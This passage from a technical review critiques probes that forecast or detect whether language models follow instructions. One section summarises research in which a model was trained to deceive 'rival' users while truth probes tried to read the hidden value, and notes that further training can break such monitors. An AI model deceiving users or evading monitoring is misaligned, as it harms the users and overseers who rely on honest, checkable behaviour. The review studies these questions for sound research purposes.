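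The paper doesn't state outright that the types were pooled. It describes one split of the 100 tasks and gives one AUROC per model, which suggests pooling. Phi-3 offers another hint, since it never failed to use a word often enough, and AUROC within a type doesn't exist without violations. Heo and colleagues point out this gap in their results on unseen types, but not in the results on unseen tasks. On the other hand, when they explain what the results are good for, their example is a probe trained on a single type. If they did train and test within types and then averaged, the objection fails, and 0.74 to 0.88 would be strong evidence for forecasting. They have published their code, so this is possible to settle. (If they pooled the types but left out the one that Phi-3 always followed, the type alone would score 0.88 for Phi-3, exactly the same as the probe.)

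Even if the types were pooled, the probes may have detected more than the type. Only 13% of Llama-2-7B's pairs compare two responses of the same type, so the pooled figure is very weak evidence of how well the probe ranks those pairs. A probe could reach 0.77 by ranking them at random and getting 81% of the other pairs right, or by ranking them perfectly and getting 74% of the others right.

Both explanations would account for the failure on unseen types, so it doesn't help to decide between them. If adherence has a different direction for each type, as Heo and colleagues suggest, a probe trained on four types should fail on the fifth. A probe that recognises types should also fail, because all the test prompts belong to one type and it has no differences between types to use.

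Heo and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions for the three keyword types, and the successes and failures formed separate groups. But Llama-2-7B followed most prompts of two of these types and few of the third, "avoid keywords". Marking every "avoid keywords" prompt as a failure and all the others as successes would give the correct label 82% of the time. The groups could therefore reflect the type of prompt rather than whether the model followed it. The separation became weaker when Heo and colleagues added the other two types.

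A probe that only recognises the instruction type may still be enough to estimate an adherence rate. If half the prompts in a new test asked Llama-2-7B to avoid keywords and half asked it to use a word several times, averaging its earlier success rates on the two types would predict 52% adherence overall, which should be about right if the new prompts were similar to the old ones. But the type can be read from the prompt and the success rates come from output grading, so the probe would contribute nothing.

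Heo and colleagues instead have in mind AI agents that must follow a fixed set of instructions across many tasks. A probe that recognised only the type of instruction would give the same forecast every time for an agent that always has to avoid certain words, so the only useful figure for that agent is the AUROC within the type.

### Testing within a type

Reporting AUROC separately for each instruction type, on tasks the probe has not seen, would resolve the doubt most directly. Heo and colleagues' dataset is rather small for this. With 30 test tasks, Llama-2-7B would produce about six adherent responses to the "avoid keywords" prompts and 24 violations, and a probe with no predictive power could score anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.76 by chance. Rotating the split until every task had served as a test case would narrow that range to about 0.36 to 0.64. Several hundred tasks per type would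 be better. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report a probe's AUROC by instruction type in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, but they probed finished responses.

Newer models fail less often, so collecting such data requires grading more responses. At Llama-2-7B's overall failure rate of 43%, a researcher has to grade about 230 responses to find 100 violations. GPT-5 failed only 4.1% of the original IFEval prompts in Dong and colleagues' test, and at that rate finding 100 violations would require grading about 2,400 responses. Harder prompts would reduce the number, but a probe trained on them might not work on ordinary ones.

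Agarwal compared probes with simple guessing, a comparison missing from Heo and colleagues' paper. Agarwal tested the recipe probes, which read activations at the end of the prompt, on 100 new dishes. Always guessing the most common outcome overall would be right 65.0% of the time, and guessing the most common outcome for each ingredient would be right 77.4% of the time. A probe with 79% accuracy would therefore beat the first baseline by 14 points but the second by less than two.

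Agarwal found that the probe outperformed the stricter baseline only modestly, and only in some middle layers. It did better for soy sauce and sugar but not for the other three ingredients. The activations therefore contained some information about the particular dish, not just about the ingredient, but far less than the comparison with 65.0% would suggest.

The model's written forecast was right 87.8% of the time and beat the baseline for four of the five ingredients. It was more accurate than any of the probes, including small neural networks that can pick up patterns a weighted sum would miss. The model could evidently infer more about its future recipe than the probes could extract from its activations. Asking the model for a forecast is therefore a serious alternative to probing it, although the model has to write an answer each time.

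### Pushing the model along the probe's direction

A probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, and Heo and colleagues tested whether moving activations in this direction makes the model follow instructions more often. Just before the response, they updated the activation vector at the last layer:

new activation = old activation + α × D

Here D is the list of probe weights and α sets the size of the push. They used a tenth of the data to choose α values between 0.1 and 0.3. For comparison, they pushed in random directions.

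| Model | Unchanged | Random direction | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

Adherence rose by two to six percentage points, and GPT-4's ratings of how well the responses did the task did not fall. Mistral's six-point gain is about 30 more adherent responses out of 510. Random pushes made every model worse, so comparing against the unchanged model is fairer than comparing against a random push. The paper gives two figures for Phi-3's normal success rate, and the unexplained difference between them is larger than Phi-3's three-point gain.

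These gains are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, Heo and colleagues trained the direction on all the prompts, including the ones they tested it on. When they held out 30% of the data, the results were similar but slightly worse. Second, they made the change at the last layer, where Phi-3's probe was weakest. A model uses its last-layer activations only to select the next token. If they applied the change only at the end of the prompt, as the description suggests, it could directly affect only the first token of the response, and any other improvement must have come from the model continuing from a different first token.

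Heo and colleagues also pushed two models in the opposite direction. Adherence fell to 54% for Mistral, compared with 56% for random directions, and to 60% for Phi-3, compared with 63%. They describe these differences as not significant.

The forward pushes are some evidence that the direction affects behaviour, since pushing along a direction that only distinguished types of prompt would not obviously have this effect. But a direction can influence adherence without measuring it well. If the same push helps a few prompts of every type, we still don't know whether prompts that start further along the direction are more likely to succeed.

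### Wording and difficulty

Heo and colleagues also examined which changes to a prompt move its activations along the probe's direction. They took 20 prompts that forbid keywords and, for each, swapped the task for one that the model should find more familiar, made the constraint easier, or had GPT-4 reword the prompt without changing its meaning. For each kind of change, they wrote five versions, averaged their activations, and measured how closely the shift from the original prompt aligned with the probe's direction. In both Llama-2 models, rewording produced a shift more closely aligned with that direction than the other two changes did.

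Heo and colleagues take this to mean that wording strongly affects whether a model follows an instruction, and that prompt engineering works by moving a prompt from the failing region of activation space to the successful one. Zhan and colleagues found in their word-count experiments that wording can matter this much. A probe that responded to such differences would be useful. But Heo and colleagues measured only the shift in activations, and don't report whether the reworded prompts that moved towards the successful region led to more adherent responses.

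The result for difficulty is less encouraging. Avoiding one word should be easier for a model than avoiding four, so a good forecast of adherence should rise when the constraint gets easier. If the score changes less when the constraint gets easier than when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, the probe may be detecting surface features of the prompt. A better test would use differently worded versions of the same request, such as the sets of near-identical prompts that Dong and colleagues built, and check whether the probe gives higher scores to the versions that the model goes on to follow.

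### Representing a constraint without following it

A probe can also detect that a constraint applies without predicting whether the model will act on it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) studies questions with a hidden requirement. The best-known example asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk" and overlook that the car has to be there.

In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, a probe identified with 88% accuracy whether the hidden requirement applied. The researchers then ran a second prompt that stated the requirement, and copied activations from that run into the run on the original question. This moved the balance between the correct answer and the shortcut by only 0.07 nats (a unit of log-probability), towards the shortcut. In another open model, Qwen3-14B, the same operation moved the balance by 6.4 nats towards the correct answer, multiplying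 its odds relative to the shortcut by about 600.

GPT-OSS-20B therefore had information about the requirement in its activations but made little use of it. Someone who used the probe's output to predict adherence would expect the model to respect the requirement in cases where it often doesn't. These requirements are implicit, but explicit constraints such as "do not use the word *experience*" carry the same risk. A model has to process the words of an instruction before it can follow or ignore it, so its activations will probably reflect the instruction either way.

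### The same limits in probes for correctness

Researchers who probe for whether a model's answer will be correct have also failed to find one direction that works across all data and tasks. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several directions that predict correctness, each tied to a kind of data or task. Many are nearly at right angles to each other, so a high score along one barely predicts the score along another. Larger models did not necessarily have better directions.

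*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) measured how much worse such probes perform on new subjects, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on the last token's activations from biographies had an AUROC of 0.66 on more biographies of the same kind and averaged 0.56 on other material, such as questions about cities, films and inventions. Probes that used summary features of the model's internal state did better, but their AUROC fell by about as much. The best of those trained on biographies dropped from 0.77 to 0.66.

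Correctness and adherence are different properties, so these results are only suggestive. But they make it less likely that Heo and colleagues' probes failed on unseen instruction types only because of the five constraints or the older models they used. Anyone who deploys a probe will probably need graded responses for each new kind of instruction.

### When the prompt or the model changes

Even for one kind of instruction, a probe may stop working when someone rewrites the system prompt or trains the model further. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that such a failure is easy to misinterpret. Its experiments use probes for truth, but these probes read activations at the end of the prompt, as probes that forecast adherence do.

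In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Suppose we train a probe to detect the true value using only conversations with allies. In all of these conversations, the true value is also the answer the model should give, so we can't tell from the training data which of the two the probe detects. The two always differ in conversations with rivals, so a probe that detects the prescribed answer will give the opposite of the true value.

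Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals. A probe trained on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had about twice as many training examples. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. Heo and colleagues' data pose a milder version of the same problem, since instruction type and adherence usually go together. A similar remedy is to train on data in which instruction type doesn't predict adherence, for example with equal numbers of successes and failures for each type.

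Jayabahu's second experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 different system prompts and left the model's weights unchanged. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each prompt, the AUROCs with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When Jayabahu trained one probe on a single reference prompt and applied it to the other 14, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. Most of the apparent differences between prompts therefore came from retraining the probe.

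Further training of the model can also break a probe that isn't retrained. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which probes' average AUROC outside their training domain fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning. The training had never used the probes, so the models had no incentive to evade them. Jayabahu did not reproduce this result. An AUROC below 0.5 means the old probe's scores are unusable, but it doesn't prove that the information is gone. However, *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, made correctness easier to predict from activations.

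After a model update, a developer has to grade some new responses before trusting the old probe. If the old probe fails, the developer can train a new one, but the old and new scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the model's adherence.

### Comparing different models

Jayabahu's approach of holding the probe fixed doesn't work between separately trained models. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers in each activation vector and Llama-2-13B has 5,120, so a probe for one can't take the other's activations as input. Mistral-7B's vectors also have 4,096 entries, but the 200th entry in Mistral has no particular relation to the 200th in Llama. Heo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their four models. We can learn a translation between two models' activations by running the same prompts through both. But the translation might keep the topic of a prompt and lose whatever predicts adherence,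 and checking this would require graded responses from the new model.

Training a separate probe for each model also puts each model's scores on a different scale. A probe fitted with a constant term has an average score on its training data close to the share of adherent responses in that data. Suppose model A followed 80% of the training prompts and model B 60%, and we then test both on a new type of constraint that A follows 55% of the time and B 65%. If the probes have learned nothing that applies to the new type, their average scores may stay near 0.8 and 0.6. They would then rank A first, only repeating the result of output grading on the training prompts, even though B is better on the new type.

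High AUROCs for both probes wouldn't make their scores comparable between models, because AUROC depends only on the order of one model's scores. AUROC can't rank the models by how well they follow instructions either, because it measures how well a probe separates one model's successes from its failures. Phi-3's probe had an AUROC of 0.88 and Mistral's had 0.74, but even a model that almost never followed instructions could have a probe with an AUROC of 1.

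To compare the models fairly, a researcher would have to correct each probe's estimate with its own graded sample, as for any imperfect grader.

### Models that only their owners can probe

Researchers have graded GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models from their text alone, but the companies that run these models don't give users the activations that probes read. A public ranking based on probes would have to leave out many of the strongest models or rely on scores from their developers.

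A developer could run a probe internally and publish the results. Outsiders would have to trust that the developer had chosen the training data, layer and cut-off fairly. They couldn't check this by applying a standard probe, because each model needs its own. They could compare the published scores with graded responses, but that would require the output grading the probe was supposed to replace.

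Outsiders could also run the prompts through an open model and train a probe on its activations to predict when the closed model will fail. The forecasts might be useful, particularly if some kinds of prompt are hard for most models. However, the training labels would still come from grading the closed model's responses, and the probe would classify prompts without using the closed model's internal signals.

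## Probes that read a finished response

When a model produces its end token, it has processed all the text a grader would read, so a probe at that point doesn't have to predict anything. Rocchetti and Ferrara, whose mismatched prompts and texts were described earlier, studied probes on finished responses in detail. They conclude that models have separate signals for adherence in different kinds of task rather than one general signal, and that these signals appear only after the response begins. Their results support the first conclusion fairly well, but they found no signal before the response because of how they built their data.

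### Nine tasks and borrowed texts

The study covers nine tasks and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. A line of code can check five of the tasks, which ask for a specific number of characters, a specific number of words, valid JSON, a sentence that includes a given word, or a sentence that leaves out a given word. The other four ask for a given topic, a given sentiment, a formal or informal register, or a toxic or non-toxic comment.

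The probed models read collected texts instead of answering the prompts themselves. For topic, sentiment, register and toxicity, all the texts came from existing datasets, such as news articles and product reviews. Half of the cases were violations, in which the text was correct for a different option of the same task.

This design is clever for a task like sentiment. A glowing review follows the instruction "Write a positive review" but violates "Write a negative review", so neither the prompt nor the text predicts the label alone. A probe can succeed only if the model has related the text to the prompt. Recognising the instruction type doesn't help either, because half the responses for every type follow the instruction. Success rates therefore don't differ between types, whereas such differences could explain the forecasts in Heo and colleagues' first paper.

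The drawback of swapping options is that it tends to produce large violations. The character-count options were 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 and 280, so even the closest wrong text misses by about 20 characters, whereas a model asked for 50 might well write 53. The word-count options were every whole number from 2 to 21, so some wrong texts miss by a single word. Accuracy was lower on the word-count task, as the table shows.

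| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Leave a word out | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JSON format | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Word count | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Register | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Include a word | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
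| Average of the nine | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| One general probe | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These accuracies are averages over every probe, layer and reading position, including the positions before the response, where the probes did little better than chance, so they understate how well a good probe can read a finished response. If the readings before, during and at the end of the response counted equally, a probe that guessed beforehand and made no mistakes afterwards would average only 0.83. The probes for character count, JSON and leaving a word out must have been nearly perfect once there was text to read. During the response, the best linear probes were right 85% to 95% of the time, and accuracy peaked again at the end token.

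Probes scored 7 to 15 points higher on "leave a word out" than on "include a word", although the two tasks should be about equally hard because they use the same 16 words and the same string search, with the answer reversed. Probes could also detect whether a word was left out in the first layers, but could detect whether one was included only in later layers. One possible reason is that changing the forbidden word rarely turns a compliant response into a violation, since a sentence that avoids "cat" usually avoids "dog" too. If so, the violations must have come from other texts, and a probe could have learned some other difference between those texts and the compliant ones. An easy check would be to test a classifier that sees the text without the prompt.

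### One probe or nine

The general probe, which Rocchetti and Ferrara trained on all nine tasks together, scored four to eight points below the specialist probes' average. Someone with a fixed list of constraints might accept this moderate loss to have a single probe.

But the general probe was trained on examples of every task, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well a probe handles a new one. To test this, Rocchetti and Ferrara ran each specialist probe on the other tasks' data. Transfer was mostly weak, which broadly agrees with the near-chance forecasts for unseen instruction types in Heo and colleagues' first paper. There were some exceptions, such as Llama's topic probe, which was right in 78% to 87% of cases on the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks.

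They also tested whether one task's probe depends on information that another task's probe uses. They trained a linear probe on task B, deleted its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell below 55%. Then they deleted all of these directions from the activations for task A and measured how much A's probe suffered:

normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

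A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5, meaning that the probe has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

Most deletions did little damage, and when one task's probe depended on another task, the reverse was often not true. In Llama, the topic probe needed information from the sentiment task and the task of leaving a word out. In Gemma, the topic and word-count probes each relied on several other tasks. Deleting the general probe's directions barely hurt most specialist probes, so those probes don't need whatever the tasks have in common. Rocchetti and Ferrara call these dependencies causal, but the deletions only affected what the probes received, so they don't show what the model uses when it writes.

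Which tasks resembled each other also depended on the model. In Gemma, including a word and leaving a word out formed a group with topic and toxicity. In Llama, leaving a word out was grouped with toxicity, sentiment and word count; including a word was grouped with register, JSON and topic; and character count stood alone. In Qwen, including a word was paired with sentiment, and register with topic. Leaving a word out and toxicity were the only two tasks grouped together in all three models. A developer who wanted to reuse graded examples from one constraint for a similar one would have to work out which constraints are similar for each model.

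Qwen's probes may not be specific to constraints. Rocchetti and Ferrara recorded activations on open-ended text with no instruction, such as a continuation of "What a beautiful", and measured their strength along the probes' directions. In Llama, the readings were close to zero for nearly every task. In Qwen, they were often higher than for prompts that did contain a constraint, which suggests that the directions reflect general features of language. Accuracy on the nine tasks would not have revealed this failure of discriminant validity. Qwen is by far the smallest of the three models, so larger models may well be more like Llama.

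### Why nothing showed before the response

Accuracy stayed near 0.5 in all three models on the tokens between the prompt and the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara's data can't support the inference they draw from this, that models do little planning to satisfy a constraint and instead monitor it as they write.

The prompt that asks for a five-word sentence is followed half the time by a five-word sentence and half the time by a sentence of some other length. A language model's activations at a given token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are identical in both cases up to the start of the response. Any probe reading those activations has to give both cases the same score, which makes it right about one and wrong about the other, so its accuracy had to be 0.5. If the balance was slightly off for some prompts, a probe could have scored a little higher by learning about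 the dataset rather than the model.

The model might have planned a perfect five-word sentence, but the researchers then fed it a sentence from their collection and labelled that instead. Forecasting a model's own behaviour requires labels that record that behaviour, as Agarwal's recipes and Heo and colleagues' first paper had. The near-chance result neither contradicts nor supports either of them, and Heo and colleagues' probes may still have recognised only the instruction type. To test planning, researchers could keep the nine tasks, let each model write its own answers, grade them, and retrain the probes on the same tokens.

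The timing of the probes' accuracy also raises a problem for the claim about monitoring. Accuracy rose sharply just after the response began and stayed high. That makes sense for sentiment, which the first few words of a review often reveal, but it would be strange for a word count, because a tenth of the way into a borrowed sentence the model hasn't yet processed the rest. If the early accuracy holds for the counting tasks too, those probes must be detecting something other than the count, perhaps a difference in how long and short texts begin.

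### Blatant and subtle violations

If swapped options make violations too easy to spot, probes should do worse on smaller mistakes. Heo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second paper, *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* The methods they tested for estimating uncertainty about whether a model had followed an instruction performed worst on subtle errors.

This result weakens the case for replacing a checker with a probe. A string search finds one forbidden word in a 500-word CV as easily as it finds twenty. The probe reads only an activation vector at the end of the text, and one word may change that vector very little. The result also makes the 85% to 95% from the nine tasks hard to use as a guide to practice, since the mistakes that capable models still make are more likely to be subtle than to be as large as writing 280 characters when asked for 30.

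Response length can also confound a probe's results. If responses that violate an instruction tend to be longer than those that follow it, any score that rises with length will seem to detect violations. A probe on a finished response is particularly prone to this problem because the activations at the last token can easily carry information about the response's length. Comparing responses of similar length would remove the problem but would require discarding some of the data.

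### When a user contradicts the system prompt

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*. Their detector is designed to detect one failure, which they call response drift. It occurs when a developer's system prompt sets a rule, such as answering only in English, the user asks for something incompatible, and the model follows the user's request instead.

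The detector works on the last layer of the model that wrote the response. It joins the activation vector at the final token to the average vector over the whole response, and passes the result through a small neural network to get a number called the energy. In training, the network sees pairs of one compliant and one drifting response, and for each pair it incurs the loss

loss = max(0, 1 + energy of compliant response − energy of drifting response)

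If the non-drifting response has an energy of −4 and the drifting one −1, the loss is 0 because the drifting response is more than 1 higher. With energies of −3 and −2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training widens the gap. A response counts as drift if its energy exceeds a chosen cut-off. Scoring a response adds very little computation if the system that runs the model already exposes its activations. Otherwise, the model has to process the finished conversation once more, without generating any text.

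Ma and colleagues trained on eight kinds of conflict, including language, letter case, word count and JSON, and tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which was above 0.99 for every model on familiar kinds of conflict. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common the violations are, so guessing doesn't always give 0.5. On Phi-3, five rival detectors scored 0.86 to 0.89 even though, to catch 95% of the drift, each of them had to flag at least 90% of the compliant responses. Guessing would probably score about 0.87 there. (That is hard to square with a dataset in which half the prompts contain no conflict, and so can't lead to drift.)

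The false-alarm rates are more informative. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of drift, the new detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of compliant responses on Mistral-7B, 5.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 35.1% on Phi-3.

However, the prompts may give the answer away. In the conflict examples, the user message contradicts the system prompt. In the ordinary examples, the user message is empty. Drift also requires a conflict by definition, so every response to an ordinary prompt counts as compliant, even one that breaks the system prompt's rule. Suppose a detector ignores the response and flags every conversation that has a user message. It catches all the drift. If ordinary and conflict prompts are equally common and the model gives in to a share f of the conflicts, its false-alarm rate is

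(1 − f) / (2 − f)

because the compliant responses consist of all the ordinary ones plus the conflicts in which the model held firm. If the model gives in 90% of the time, that is 0.1 / 1.1, or 9%. At 50% it is 33%, and at 97% it is about 3%. Depending on how often each model gave in, this trivial detector could match the false-alarm rates that Ma and colleagues report. Since a model's activations while it writes reflect the whole prompt, their network could have learned the same shortcut.

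They also tested the detector on conflicts left out of training, which came from another benchmark and involved language detection, translation and verb extraction. It still did well, with areas under the curve of 0.87 to 0.98 and false-alarm rates of 10% to 45%. Giving in to a user may change the activations in a similar way whatever the rule was. Or the detector may recognise contradictory instructions, which both sets of conflicts contain. One could distinguish these explanations by testing, only on conversations with a conflict, whether the detector separates responses where the model kept to the rule from those where it gave in.

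Another reason for caution is that changing the margin in the loss from 1 to 1.5 lowered the area for Llama-2-7B from 0.997 to 0.793, and changing it to 0.5 lowered the area to 0.857. Such a big effect is surprising because a network can scale up its energies to meet a larger margin. It may partly reflect chance differences between training runs, since the paper lists a single random seed.

Even if none of these doubts holds up, it isn't clear who needs the detector for these constraints. Ma and colleagues labelled the responses with a program that checks for JSON, forbidden words, length and so on, and then had the detector classify them without it. A developer could run the same program in deployment.

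### Probes on a separate judge

In the experiments with supplied texts, researchers apply a probe to the activations of a model reading text it may not have written. This is close to using the model as a judge, except that they don't ask it for a verdict. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do ask for one in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They show a small Qwen3 model a question, a response and one criterion from a marking scheme, and ask whether the response satisfies the criterion. They then apply a linear probe to the activations at the last token of that request. GPT-4o supplied the labels.

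On science questions, the model with 1.7 billion parameters judged poorly when it wrote out its verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 0.443 (the average of the F1 scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria). Comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave 0.449, while a probe on the same model reached 0.835. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that small models' written evaluations are worse than a large judge's, and trains probes to predict the large judge's scores. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) also found probes more accurate and more efficient than a judge's written or probability-based verdicts.

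The probe needed little training data. Its macro-F1 was 0.767 with 50 training questions, 0.805 with 100, 0.818 with 250, 0.828 with 500 and 0.834 with 1,000. Each question came with two responses and seven or eight criteria on average, so even the smallest set contained about 750 labels. GPT-4o produced roughly 1,550 labels per dollar. Labelling cost $11.62 for the main probe and $2.43 for a smaller one that Xie and colleagues used in reinforcement learning.

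A probe's advantage over written verdicts depends on the judge model. On a second dataset, of general questions, the probe on an 8B model had a weighted accuracy of 0.914, against 0.907 for the "Yes" and "No" probabilities and 0.888 for written verdicts. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7B model to write verdicts, it reached 0.902 on this dataset, above the probe's 0.875. On the science questions, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of written verdicts only to 0.708, well below the probe's. So a probe helps most when the judge is small and its written verdicts poorly reflect the information in its activations, though fine-tuning the judge to write better verdicts sometimes makes the probe unnecessary.

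The smaller probe was then used as the reward to train a 4B Qwen model on science questions. The model's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With written verdicts from an 8B judge as the reward, the score rose to 0.594, and judging used 10.7 times as much judge time (25 hours instead of 2.3). The whole run took only 1.26 times as long, because the judging ran in parallel and the other training steps required the same work.

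The probe saves a lot of judge time, but the difference in quality could be noise. The scores come from only 100 test questions, and their 95% intervals (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662) overlap widely. The comparison may also favor the probe, because GPT-4o gave the final scores and the probe, unlike the 8B judge, was trained to match GPT-4o's judgments. A probe on the 8B model agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often on fixed responses, but training with that probe ended at a lower score, 0.506, so better agreement did not guarantee a better reward.

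These methods still grade outputs, but with a grader that takes less compute. The probe reads a judge model's activations as the judge processes the text of the response. The judge need not be the model that wrote the response, and the probe doesn't use the writer's internal state. Unlike probes on the writer's own activations, such a probe can grade GPT-5 or Claude from their text alone, and a single probe can grade every model on the same scale.

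The probe also has a grader's weaknesses. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other models to the science test, the probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.741. Half of the enlarged test consisted of the old responses, so the probe probably scored below 0.741 on the new ones. A corrected adherence rate becomes inaccurate when error rates change with the model that wrote the response. A probe trained on science also scored lower on medicine (0.718) than one trained on medicine (0.782).

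Probes can also help decide when to trust a judge. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that a judge's activations just before its verdict predict whether the verdict would change if the two answers being compared swapped places. This worked for four judges, and the probes transferred from one benchmark to another without adaptation. A lab could use these predictions to choose which verdicts to rerun or send to a person.

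### Which constraints leave room for a probe

The specialist probes in the nine-task study did best on the five tasks that a line of code can check, where probes aren't needed. They averaged 0.79 for Gemma, 0.79 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen on those tasks, compared with 0.70, 0.73 and 0.63 on topic, sentiment, register and toxicity. A string search can find a forbidden word with almost no compute, so a probe that is right 90% of the time would only add mistakes.

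Any gain therefore has to come from constraints that need a judge. Probes could improve on judges there, since even the best judge in Wen and colleagues' tests missed or misreported many violations. But the evidence for probes is weakest on these constraints. Rocchetti and Ferrara's informal texts are informal throughout, so they don't show whether a probe would catch an email that slips into slang only in its last paragraph. Xie and colleagues cover softer criteria, and a person who checked 600 of GPT-4o's labels agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. A probe would be most useful for criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity, but most of the disagreements were about these three, so the training labels for them are the least reliable.

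A fairer test would use a model's own responses to requests about tone, each labeled by people. Three graders could score these responses: a probe on the activations of the model that wrote them, a probe on the activations of a small judge model, and a large judge model that writes its verdicts. If the first probe did no better than the second, the only benefit of access to the writer's internal state would be to avoid running a small model over the text once.

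## Attention to the instruction as a measure

An attention readout is easier to compute than a probe score because it needs no training on graded responses. Two studies have compared attention to constraints in successful and failed responses, but they define failure differently, so their opposite results can both be right. Li and colleagues counted a response as failed if it broke a constraint, and found that attention to the constraints dropped more when reasoning had made a model's adherence worse. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, counted a response as failed if it got the task wrong, and found more attention to the constraints in failed responses. Both studies report only group averages, and neither shows that attention can be used to determine whether a single response adheres.

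### Two formulas

Li and colleagues use the plain average introduced earlier, the mean attention weight on the tokens that state the constraint. To compare whole answers, they also average over the answer's tokens, separately for each layer. They do this for an answer the model wrote directly and for one it wrote after reasoning, and call the difference the attention drop.

Qi and colleagues compare attention to the constraints with chance by dividing the constraints' share of the high-attention tokens by their share of the context. They average this ratio over all heads in the last four layers.

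The two formulas can give opposite results for the same change. Suppose constraints make up 10% of the context and supply 3 of the 10 high-attention tokens, for a score of 0.3 / 0.1, or 3. The context then doubles as the model writes, so constraints make up only 5% of it, and they now supply 2 of the 10 high-attention tokens. The score rises to 0.2 / 0.05, or 4, even though attention has moved away from the constraints and the plain average would very likely fall.

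### Reasoning lowers adherence and attention

When Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before answering, adherence on IFEval fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed (90.6% to 90.2%). Only Mixtral improved, from 53.0% to 56.4%. After reading the responses, Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps with formats and unusual wording requirements, but hurts when the model focuses on content and misses a word limit, or adds something helpful, such as a translation, that breaks a rule.

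Attention was measured in only two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, so the effect on attention in Llama-3-8B is unknown. When the models reasoned before answering, adherence fell from 35.9% to 31.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 49.0% to 40.7% in Llama-3.2-1B. In most cases, the constraint tokens also got less attention during the answer. The average drop in attention was larger where reasoning hurt adherence than where it helped, especially in the early and middle layers.

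Much of the general drop could come from length alone. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the model is 100 tokens into its answer, and attention is spread evenly. Each token gets a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. If the model first writes 300 tokens of reasoning, each token gets 1/500, or 0.002. Attention to the constraint falls by 60%, even though the constraint gets its proportional share both times.

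This doesn't explain as easily why attention dropped more when reasoning hurt adherence, since the model reasoned in both groups. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and adherence. But a raw drop tends to be larger when the attention weights start high, as they do with short prompts, so the comparison should also match the groups for prompt length.

In one example from Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to write a haiku in Italian without commas. It did so, but they counted a violation because the reasoning before the haiku contained commas. If they graded the small models the same way, some of the recorded violations aren't in the answer, and attention during the answer can't explain them.

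Li and colleagues call low constraint attention "predictive" of failures caused by reasoning, but they give no AUROC or accuracy for single responses. To decide whether a model should reason on each prompt, they trained a separate classifier, built on Qwen2.5-7B, instead of using attention. The classifier was typically right in 75% to 92% of validation cases.

### Failed tasks show more attention

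Qi and colleagues wanted to know whether constraints make models worse at the task itself. They first collected problems that a model could solve, then derived constraints from its own correct solutions. If a solution had 20 sentences and never used the word "metal", for example, the constraints might ask for at least 18 sentences and forbid "metal". They added five such constraints to the problem and had the model solve it again. The share of problems it still solved is its SustainScore:

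SustainScore = problems solved with and without the constraints / problems solved without them

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 91.4%. GLM-Z1-32B kept only 38.2% of its successes on programming tasks.

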